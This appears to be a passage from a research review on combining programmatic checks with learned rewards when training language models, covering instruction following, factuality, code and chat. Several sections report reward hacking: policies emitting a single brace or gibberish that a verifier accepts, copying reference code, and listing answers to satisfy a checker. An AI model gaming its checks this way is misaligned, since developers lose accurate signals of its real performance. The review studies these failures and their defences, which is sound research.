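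Across all five cases, CALIF kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction and lost no quality on average. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, CALIF's responses had a 78.1% win rate against those from check-only training, counting each tie as half a win. CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of the 45 rubric comparisons. These results come from one paper, which tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and used no human ratings.

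### Likelihood or learned preference?

A preference score can favour writing better than anything the policy currently produces, while likelihood under the old model measures only how typical a response is. CALIF's bonus is also flat across its range, so an excellent answer earns no more than an average one. The method tries to preserve existing quality, so it would do little for a model that writes badly to begin with. A fluent answer with a factual error may also be likely under the old model.

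Some constraints also make good answers look unusual. If every word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, a model given only the request will assign a low probability to even the best summary. The old model may have broken the rule and written an ordinary summary, which would set the lower bound too high for any response that follows the rule. This may be one reason CALIF loses more than half of the compliance gain.

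CALIF has no separate judge whose preferences the policy could exploit, and it needs at most one extra pass of the frozen model over each response. The researchers compared CALIF with rewards that add the same 0.1 bonus when a response satisfies at least one constraint and a prompted model rates it above a threshold. One version used the starting model as its own judge, and the other used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

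| Starting model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | Likelihood range (CALIF) | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | Starting model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 30B judge | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3, 4B with reasoning | Likelihood range (CALIF) | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3, 4B with reasoning | Starting model as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3, 4B with reasoning | 30B judge | 41.0 | 5.32 |

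The larger judge produced the best quality in both cases, and CALIF produced the best compliance. The quality scores are not fully independent, because the judges used in training followed the same rating instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation. The nine rubric measures used other criteria, and CALIF beat both judges on all nine for Tülu 3 and on six for Qwen3.

These judges are prompted language models, so the experiment doesn't test CALIF against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The closest comparison is the mixed run by Pyatkin and colleagues, which started from the same Tülu 3 model and scored 30 on IFBench, compared with CALIF's 29.8. The two papers measured writing quality differently, so we can't tell which method preserved it better.

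### VerIF and STAIF: chat scores that mostly held up

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), from the group that also built RewardAgent, rewarded two kinds of constraint together. Programs checked length, format and keywords, which the paper calls hard constraints. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checked whether the response met all the soft constraints, such as style and content. The programs and the model each gave a score of 0 or 1, and the reward was the average of the two.

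A preliminary test supported this division. The researchers used pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint, and counted how often each checker picked the one that didn't. Programs picked correctly in 60.6% of the pairs testing hard constraints and 13.2% of those testing soft constraints, compared with 31.5% and 48.1% for QwQ-32B.

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, argue for training on soft and hard constraints separately. Their first stage resembles DPO and covers only soft constraints. For each instruction, the model learns to favour one good response over three bad ones. Another model wrote the bad ones by answering versions of the instruction with half the soft constraints removed, all of them removed, or all of them reversed. The second stage uses GRPO and rewards the model for the share of hard constraints its response satisfies. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored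 87.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 when both stages covered all the constraints.

| Method and starting model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerIF, Tülu 3 after SFT | 68.4 → 84.5 | 7.9 → 22.0 | 6.3 → 7.0 |
| VerIF, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 → 75.6 | 16.6 → 15.5 | 5.7 → 5.9 |
| STAIF, Tülu 3 after SFT | 68.3 → 90.4 | not reported | 6.3 → 7.1 |
| STAIF, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.4 → 87.0 | not reported | 7.4 → 7.5 |

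Model judges score both chat benchmarks, and neither was used to provide training rewards. The only drop is 1.1 points on AlpacaEval, which is a small trade-off at most. In Tülu 3, chat performance improved considerably.

The effect probably depends a great deal on the starting model, since the same reward could improve a model that writes poorly and worsen one that writes well. Both groups began with the version of Tülu 3 that had no preference tuning, so it had little chat quality to lose. Peng and colleagues raised its AlpacaEval score to 22.0, while check-only training had lowered the preference-tuned version's score to 21.3. The two evaluations differ in their details, so the similarity of these scores may be a coincidence.

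VerIF's soft constraints, which made up about 78% of the constraints in its training data, may also have served as a substitute for a quality score. Peng and colleagues derived them from existing responses in instruction datasets by asking a model which constraints each response satisfied, so they describe features of real answers.

When Peng and colleagues dropped the judge and rewarded only the programs' results, the IFEval score still rose from 68.4 to 74.7. But the score on CFBench, which covers a much wider range of constraints, fell from the starting model's 63 to 59. With the judge included, it rose to 72. This hints that rewarding only the constraints programs can check makes a model worse at following other constraints, although the result comes from a single run, for which they give no chat scores.

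The judge, QwQ-32B, occupied eight GPUs and took up roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its verdicts ran on one GPU and still brought the policy to 80.0 on IFEval.

The evidence that STAIF protects quality is weaker. Hong and colleagues conclude that it doesn't sacrifice quality to satisfy the checks, but their only measure of conversation is MT-Bench, which can miss a change. In VerIF's second row, MT-Bench rose slightly while AlpacaEval fell. Hong and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and report MT-Bench only before the first stage and after the second. If the preference stage raised chat quality and the check-only stage then lowered it, those two scores wouldn't show the drop.

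## What happens in factual writing, code and chat, where tools check part of an answer?

A word counter measures very little of what makes an answer good. Checking the claims in a biography or running a program's tests measures much more, so a response that passes is less likely to be useless. But a true statement may be irrelevant to the question, and a working program may be unreadable. Ordinary conversation often contains nothing a tool can check, so researchers instead study how training on checkable problems affects a model's chat responses.

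### How a search tool checks an essay

VeriScore, a scoring method from 2024, checks long answers in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the claims that evidence could confirm, such as a date of birth, and skips opinions and advice.
2. A program sends each claim to a search engine and collects the results.
3. A language model decides whether the results support the claim.

Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported. If search results support 15 of the 20 claims in a biography, its precision is 75%.

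Language models do two of the three steps, so the check itself makes mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues compared VeriScore with two people who labelled the same 300 claims. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Rule-based maths checkers also err towards rejecting correct answers. VeriScore treats a true claim as false if there is no evidence for it online, so the result depends on the source of evidence. When the researchers used each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the precision of long biographies fell by about 20 points.

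### Why accurate answers can be poor answers

A response that makes only one claim, and a true one, has a precision of 100%, while a response with 50 claims has to get all 50 right to match it. Training on precision alone therefore favours short or evasive answers. If training also rewards the number of true claims, a model could score well by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question.

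Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw a milder case in early experiments at Meta. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward has three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

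Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a model judge rates the response better than one from the original model. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The extra 1 in the denominator also discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5, while an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82.

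Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with different versions of this reward. The results are averages over six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with the original model that give the win rate, while a smaller model supplied the judgements during training.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
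| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward term, answers contained more true claims, but the judge rated them worse. The model had started to add facts less relevant to the question, and the detail term made this worse.

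Adding the judge raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. At a weight of 0.1, a favourable verdict adds about as much reward as ten points of precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the relevance bonus stays that small even when all the answers to a prompt are equally accurate. They recommend rewarding precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail.

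This is good evidence that a learned score can protect a quality that a factual check misses. However, the evidence comes from one model, and no people rated the answers. VeriScore also measured the final precision, although different models did the extraction and verification.

The method takes a lot of computation. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per response. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but the checking alone used 32 GPUs.

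### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They collect up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a program retrieves the passages most relevant to each response, and a language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the response. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise.

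The binary reward removes the incentive to pad answers with irrelevant facts. If six of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding ten true but irrelevant ones raises its precision from 60% to 80%, but its binary reward stays at 0 because the original errors remain. Extra claims never help, and each one risks adding an error. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 passes 21% of the time.

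The binary reward therefore favours short answers, and "I don't know" always receives the full reward. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from giving that answer every time. In one ablation with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers, and its chat score fell. Tripling the weight prevented this.

The main results for Qwen3-8B were much better than that failure might suggest:

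| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Model judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary check | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The binary check removed more errors than VeriScore did and left the two chat scores almost unchanged. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims the model dropped were false. Scores on maths and programming held steady or rose slightly, while the IFEval score fell by two points.

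On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time when the prompt allowed it. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model was as accurate as before, so training hadn't erased the facts.

This is the most favourable result for a check without any learned quality score, but two details weaken it. The researchers stopped training if any of their general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so the benchmarks used to evaluate the model had also helped to select it. The VeriScore baseline also appears to have had no relevance term. Its loss on AlpacaEval matches what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found with precision alone, and it doesn't show that the binary check beats their full reward.

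Training on the judge's rating made the answers slightly less accurate. The judge gave higher ratings for elaborate detail and hardly penalized errors. In one example, correcting a factual mistake raised the answer's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Reruns and successors

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them all the same way. None clearly beat the original model. With Meta's three-term reward, precision on biographies rose by about one point and the number of supported claims fell slightly. But this run used a tenth of the published training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters, so it is weak evidence of what the full method would achieve.

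Their analysis of the reward is more useful. They found that the factual term outweighed the relevance term, so the total reward rose as an answer included more true but irrelevant claims. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, though that seems to be the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The short training run doesn't show that this incentive led the model to add irrelevant claims.

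They also reran FLAME, a 2024 method that ranks answers to factual questions by precision and answers to other prompts by a preference score, then trains on the ranked pairs. Accuracy improved again, but the rerun did not support the original claim that helpfulness does not fall. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The team had to replace the unreleased reward models and the retired judge, which may explain part of the difference.

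Other projects fill the gap in different ways. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference model's score to its factual rewards to keep answers readable, and penalizes excessive length. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model attaches a confidence level to each claim, and a program builds the answer from the claims that are confident enough. A judge then decides whether this filtered answer is still relevant to the question, which directly tests for the evasive answers that filtering could produce. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the VeriScore reward and the binary check as standard baselines for its method.

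### What tests miss in code

Tests check a program only on the inputs they include. The Fibonacci function in Lambert's textbook has to pass three assertions, but a function that passes them could still have meaningless variable names, take days to compute the sixtieth number, or crash on a negative input. The first fault makes the code hard to maintain, and the other two are bugs that the tests don't cover.

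A learned score might help with either kind of fault, but most experiments measure only whether the program works. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a model to score software repairs without running them, and combines that score with test results during reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the model trained with both solved 54.8% on the first attempt, about three points more than the one trained on tests alone.

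The paper also reports results on four other software benchmarks. Their averages are:

| Feedback during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 27.7 |
| Learned score alone | 25.9 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 14.5 |

Training on the learned score alone made faster progress at first, because the score differs between repairs that all fail the tests, but it levelled off at a lower result. Using a poorly calibrated reward model, whose scores poorly predict the chance of success, did far more harm than leaving out the tests.

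The three-point gain is therefore in working code. SWE-RM's benchmarks don't measure whether a person would find the repairs readable. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends keeping test results as the main reward and supplementing them with learned scores where tests are sparse or slow. It describes rewards that adjust this balance as a new area. One of its examples, Posterior-GRPO, counts the preference reward only when the program runs successfully, which is a form of gating.

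### VARL: learning from human examples

Preference models aren't the only source of a learned score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use examples of human work, with no ratings or comparisons. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains two models together. The policy writes responses, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell them from human ones. The reward is

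$$R=c\,D(\phi(y),x)$$

where *c* is again the check result and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response. $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the response that the discriminator sees. For code, the researchers remove the policy's reasoning, since the human examples don't include any.

This is a hard gate. A probability can't be negative, so a passing response never scores below a failing one. The logarithm of the probability, which is common in adversarial training, is negative and would have scored passing responses below failing ones.

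A discriminator also behaves differently from a preference model as training goes on. Suppose that 20% of human programmers fix a certain kind of bug by rewriting the whole function, while the policy does so 80% of the time. For an ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of both, the probability that a rewrite is human is

$$D=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8}=0.2$$

and the probability for a small edit is 0.8. The policy therefore learns to make more small edits. Once it rewrites functions 20% of the time, both probabilities are 0.5 and the incentive disappears. A fixed preference model that favoured small edits would go on favouring them until the policy made nothing else.

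The discriminator thus discourages the policy from overusing any one pattern. But it rewards responses for resembling the human examples, including their faults, and may give a low score to a response that is better than any of them. A preference model, by contrast, can favour writing that no one in the training data produced.

Damani and colleagues used VARL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 faulty programs from coding competitions, then tested it on 500 others. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on tests alone. The model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to, while VARL's edits were close in size to human ones. Training on the discriminator alone also kept edits small but didn't improve correctness.

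Small edits are easier to review, so this is some of the best evidence that training on tests can damage a quality of code that the tests don't measure, and that a learned signal can protect it. But a program can easily measure edit size, so a simple penalty on large edits might have worked about as well. The main comparison doesn't directly measure readability or ease of maintenance.

In another experiment, the researchers trained policies on number puzzles with a deliberately faulty checker. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while the policy trained with the checker alone learned to exploit the fault.

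No program can check whether a story is good, so the researchers used a model judge as the check. A story passes if the judge prefers it to a human story written for the same prompt. The discriminator sees a compressed description of each story. With a different judge, GPT-5.5, VARL's stories beat the human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone also raised the win rate, but made the stories less varied and less like human ones in features such as tone and genre. The result shows that a discriminator can offset a judge's narrow preferences, but because both parts of this reward are learned, it doesn't test whether a discriminator can offset the limits of a tool.

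### What maths training does to chat

Bhaskar and colleagues compared maths-trained models with preference-trained ones, and also ran a smaller experiment that is much easier to interpret. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from examples to write out its reasoning before answering, and trained it in three separate runs of 120 steps, starting from the same model each time. One run used maths problems with an answer check, one used everyday requests with a preference reward, and the third alternated between batches of the two.

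| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Maths only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both, alternating | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

(WildBench scores chat from −100 to 100, where 0 means as good as a reference answer from GPT-4.)

Maths training barely changed chat performance. The result was similar for a version of the model that answered without reasoning, with AlpacaEval falling from 26.8 to 25.3 and WildBench rising from −10.6 to −7.4. The maths-trained models in the larger comparison therefore probably scored badly in chat because they had never learned to do it well, rather than because maths training had damaged it. However, the run was short and the starting model had little chat quality to lose. A model that had gone through full preference training would be a harder test.

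The alternating run kept nearly all of the gain in maths and most of the gain on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. Only half of its training steps were on chat, which explains some of the shortfall. In a separate experiment, a model trained on about half the chat prompts, with no maths, scored 48.5 on AlpacaEval. If that model was also trained on each prompt once, then less chat training lowered the score by about 4 points and adding maths lowered it by about another 9.

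Maths training can even improve chat in a model that has had no other training after pretraining. SimpleRL-Zoo, which other researchers made by training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on maths, scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 4.5 for the base model. The prompt formats may differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. Base models often ramble or fail to answer at all, and learning to finish a maths solution presumably helps with both.

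The order of training may also matter, since specializing in maths first may make chat harder to teach. OpenThinker2-7B learned mathematical reasoning by imitating a stronger model. When Bhaskar and colleagues then trained it with the preference reward, its average score on chat and creative writing rose from 37.4 to 40.5. Another model from the Qwen2.5 family, without the maths specialization, reached 48.3 with the same reward. The starting models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

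### Reasoning with a preference reward

That project mainly aimed to find out whether reasoning helps in conversation. In its method, RLMT (reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking), the policy writes a plan and then a response, and a preference model scores only the response. For each model, the researchers trained a second copy with the same reward but no planning.

For the four starting models that had first learned from examples, the copies that planned averaged 3 to 8 points higher across three chat benchmarks than the copies that didn't. The best result came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 44.0 with planning and 35.8 without. In a blind human comparison on 50 prompts, a different planning model beat its counterpart 62% of the time. That agrees with the model judges, but 50 prompts are too few to rule out chance.

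The choice of preference model mattered more than the planning. When a weaker preference model, ArmoRM, replaced the usual one, the average chat score of one planning model fell from 35.4 to 14.8. With a newer and stronger preference model, the chat score rose from 35.4 to 39.0, but the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 61.7 to 47.7.

Preference training also lowered IFEval scores in most of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with planning, the score fell from 72.3 to 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a preference model has trouble detecting whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". NVIDIA's first Nemotron-Cascade models also scored lower on IFEval after RLHF.

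Reasoning models may also be weaker on factual accuracy, which neither a maths check nor a preference score measures reliably. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with related models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1's factual precision was 10 points below that of DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below that of Qwen2.5-32B. The GPT-4o judge still preferred the reasoning models' answers, 55% and 68% of the time respectively. The researchers suspect the cause is training that focused on maths and code instead of factual accuracy. They didn't test this, and the developers had also trained the reasoning models on other tasks, so there could be another explanation.

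## How does a policy exploit each reward, and does the other catch it?

A reward can also mis-score the quality it is meant to measure. Reward models sometimes give high scores to bad answers, and test suites sometimes pass broken programs. Training makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not they deserve the score, so a policy can exploit a flaw in either reward. A response that wrongly scores well on one reward may still score poorly on the other. Whether that helps depends on how the pipeline combines the rewards and whether they share the same flaws.

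### When a learned score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization happens when a learned score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as the stage at which a higher score means lower true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in a synthetic experiment, which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against imperfect proxies of that model. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

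*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain is back to zero at $e\,d^*$, which is about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. The proxy's own score gives no warning of the peak.

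*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, during R1's development, the score from the helpfulness reward model rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. A benchmark with a programmatic check therefore revealed a fault in the learned reward. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

Over that whole stage, the Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 and the ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard result is not fully independent of the training, because DeepSeek had labelled the reward model's training pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format. Apart from the Codeforces curve, the report has no comparison run that used preference rewards for longer.

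### A maths verifier that accepted a single bracket

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based maths verifiers. The rules were right about more than 99% of the answers they accepted, but missed 14% of correct answers on average. To recover these, the researchers consulted a small language model whenever the rule rejected an answer. Either verifier could therefore grant the reward:

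$$R=\max(c_{\text{rule}},\,c_{\text{model}})$$

The 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o served as an "oracle" and graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems. GPT-4o's grades had agreed closely with human ones.

The policy averaged 57.3 on maths benchmarks when trained with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rule alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that verifier to judge answers more accurately. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above the oracle reward, which later fell steeply. The policy was producing answers that consisted of a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them. The best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6.

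The table compares three of the verifiers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct. Precision and recall are calculated only on answers that the rule had rejected.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by empty symbols | Fooled by gibberish | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | Close to oracle |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Split after about 450 iterations |
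| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Within 0.004 of oracle |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but not safe to train against. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf verifier. But the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned one, and both verifiers were about equally easy to fool with empty symbols. The policy may have found an exploit in one run and not the other by chance.

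xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first. The researchers think this reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. Size is an unlikely explanation for xVerify's advantage, since a version with half a billion parameters also resisted the attacks, but its training data may have helped.

All three verifiers judge whether an answer matches a reference. A preference model has no reference answer, so the 450 iterations and the attack rates don't apply to it. More generally, accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to accuracy on responses that a policy has optimized. *SWE-RM* found something similar with two reward models for software repair. They were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other.

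The maths run also shows why the combination rule matters. The rule-based check correctly rejected the lone brace, but the learned verifier could override that result. Requiring both to accept a response would have denied this exploit any reward, but it would also have lost the correct answers in unusual formats that the learned verifier was there to recover. A basic test that the response contains a readable answer might have blocked the exploit while losing fewer of those answers.

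### Passing a check without solving the task

Models have found many ways to exploit rule-based rewards, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described as resistant to manipulation. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast GPU code, early models copied the reference implementation instead of writing their own. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) asked models to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained on checked rewards often listed each train's direction instead, which satisfied the verifier.

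A faulty check doesn't always lead to growing exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using five random seeds and 400 steps. One set of runs used the original tests (about three per task), and the other used about 105 different tests per task.

The weak tests accepted many programs that the larger suite rejected. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these and judged 48% to be wrong. Yet the policy didn't produce more of them as training went on, and the runs with stronger tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training appears to have preserved existing errors without teaching the policy to cheat. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

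The idealized update from the discussion of crowding out, which multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta c}$, gives a possible explanation. Suppose that honest solutions have probability *h* and wrong programs that pass have probability *f*. Training multiplies both by the same factor, so the share of passing programs that are wrong stays at

$$\frac{f}{f+h}$$

If the policy can solve the task, honest solutions keep their share of the rewarded responses. If it can't, *h* is zero and every rewarded response is an exploit. *Kevin* reports this on hard tasks, where GRPO made the problem worse by giving a single exploit among seven honest failures an advantage of +2.65. *Kevin* switched to a more capable starting model and gave zero reward to code that called the forbidden library functions.

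Other defences also work on the check itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing verifiers, which means feeding them many unusual inputs to find wrong answers they accept. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and compared their results on the two test suites. This comparison predicted fairly well where wrong programs would earn rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking during training whether some responses are actually correct and using the results to correct the update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested a set of interventions that included penalties for detected exploits, and the best ones brought a 4-billion-parameter model close to one trained without the loophole.

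### Can a learned score catch a faulty check?

A learned score can reduce exploitation if it favours honest solutions over the ones that fool the check. In the idealized update, adding a learned score with weight *w* changes the ratio of exploits to honest passes to

$$\frac{f}{h}\;e^{\eta w(s_f-s_h)}$$

where $s_f$ and $s_h$ are the learned scores of the exploits and the honest solutions. Suppose that exploits start as 20% of passing programs, and training continues until $\eta w=2$:

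| Learned score of exploits | Exploits as a share of passing programs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 below honest solutions | 8% |
| Equal to honest solutions | 20% |
| 0.5 above honest solutions | 40% |

A reward model that prefers the exploit therefore makes the problem worse than using the check alone.

*SWE-RM* comes closest to testing this on real software. Its three-point gain came from adding a learned score to the test results, but the experiment didn't measure how often a repair passed the tests without fixing the bug. The gain could therefore come entirely from finer feedback on genuine attempts to fix the bug.

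The reward also limits how much the learned score can discourage an exploit. A patch that passes gets 1 plus its learned score, which lies between 0 and 1, and a finished patch that fails gets only its score. Suppose an exploit passes with a score of 0.1, while three honest failures score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The GRPO formula gives the exploit an advantage of +1.67. If two honest passes, each scoring 0.9, replace the failures that scored 0.6 and 0.4, the exploit's advantage falls to −0.42. The learned score therefore discourages the exploit only when the group contains enough honest passes. HERO's bands have the same limitation, because they keep every pass above every failure.

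VARL has the strongest result for a learned signal, on number puzzles with a faulty checker, but its discriminator learned from human examples rather than preferences. In the word-limit experiments, bonuses from a model judge also kept writing quality up, but the checks there worked correctly and only measured too little.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a preference score when the test suite or answer checker is faulty. A direct experiment would train on the same weak tests with and without the score, then run held-out tests on the programs each policy writes. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses suitable measures in its coding task, separately counting how often a policy games the visible tests and how often its programs pass held-out ones.

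### Setting the KL penalty by route

Mixed pipelines can restrain the policy more on prompts scored by a learned reward model than on verifiable prompts. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for images and text trained on batches that mix both kinds. The KL coefficient is 0.00001 on prompts scored by the reward model, to reduce reward hacking, and 0 on verifiable prompts, to let the policy explore freely.

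Other projects use much larger coefficients. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses 0.01 with a learned verifier, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports using 0.001 in its first stage of reinforcement learning and keeping most of that stage's settings for the second. If a response's log-probability is 100 higher under the policy than under the reference model, a coefficient of 0.00001 subtracts 0.001 points from its reward, while 0.01 subtracts a full point. Seed1.5-VL's penalty therefore looks very weak unless the policy moves far from the reference model, though implementations add up the penalty differently, so the coefficients are only roughly comparable.

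DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the policy could move between replacements, but not over the whole run.

More recently, Lambert's *Q&A 3* described the default at leading developers as "quiet omission" of the KL penalty on checked rewards, citing Kimi K3's report, which never mentions a KL term. This makes it hard to tell how many developers still set the penalty differently for checked and learned rewards.

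There is also little evidence that the penalty improves the outcome. In the 2022 study of over-optimization, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that the penalty mainly slows optimization, and that stopping the run earlier might work as well.

Setting the penalty by route still helps in a mixed run, because the penalty on chat prompts compares the policy's chat responses with the reference model's and so resists changes in chat even when maths updates cause them. Without a penalty on maths prompts, nothing similar resists changes in the policy's maths responses.

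### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model learns from responses that existed before the run. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any of these, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can sample current rollouts, have people or a stronger model judge them, and retrain the reward model on both the old and new comparisons. The high-scoring rollouts are the most useful to judge, since exploits will be among them.

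*SWE-RM* offers indirect support for combining the two kinds of data. It compared reward models trained on the policy's own attempts, on another model's attempts, and on both. With a smaller coding policy, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.033 for the mixture, 0.148 for the policy's own attempts, and 0.113 for the other model's. With a larger policy, its own attempts alone did slightly better than the mixture (0.067 against 0.082). The researchers trained each reward model only once, so they didn't test refreshing the reward model during a run.

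One baseline in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* retrains the reward model on outputs from a model built to exploit it. For rewards that use written rubrics, developers can update the criteria instead. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that updating rubrics can help, but that detecting exploits from the rollouts remains difficult.

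Retraining a reward model can shift all of its scores, so a cut-off used to combine the two rewards, such as the 7 used by Pyatkin and colleagues, would need recalibrating. HERO's bands avoid this problem because they rescale the scores within each group.

### Stopping on a judge outside training

A judge that supplies no reward can show when the training score no longer reflects the quality of the responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One language model scored each response against a rubric during training, and three stronger models from different developers scored the checkpoints.

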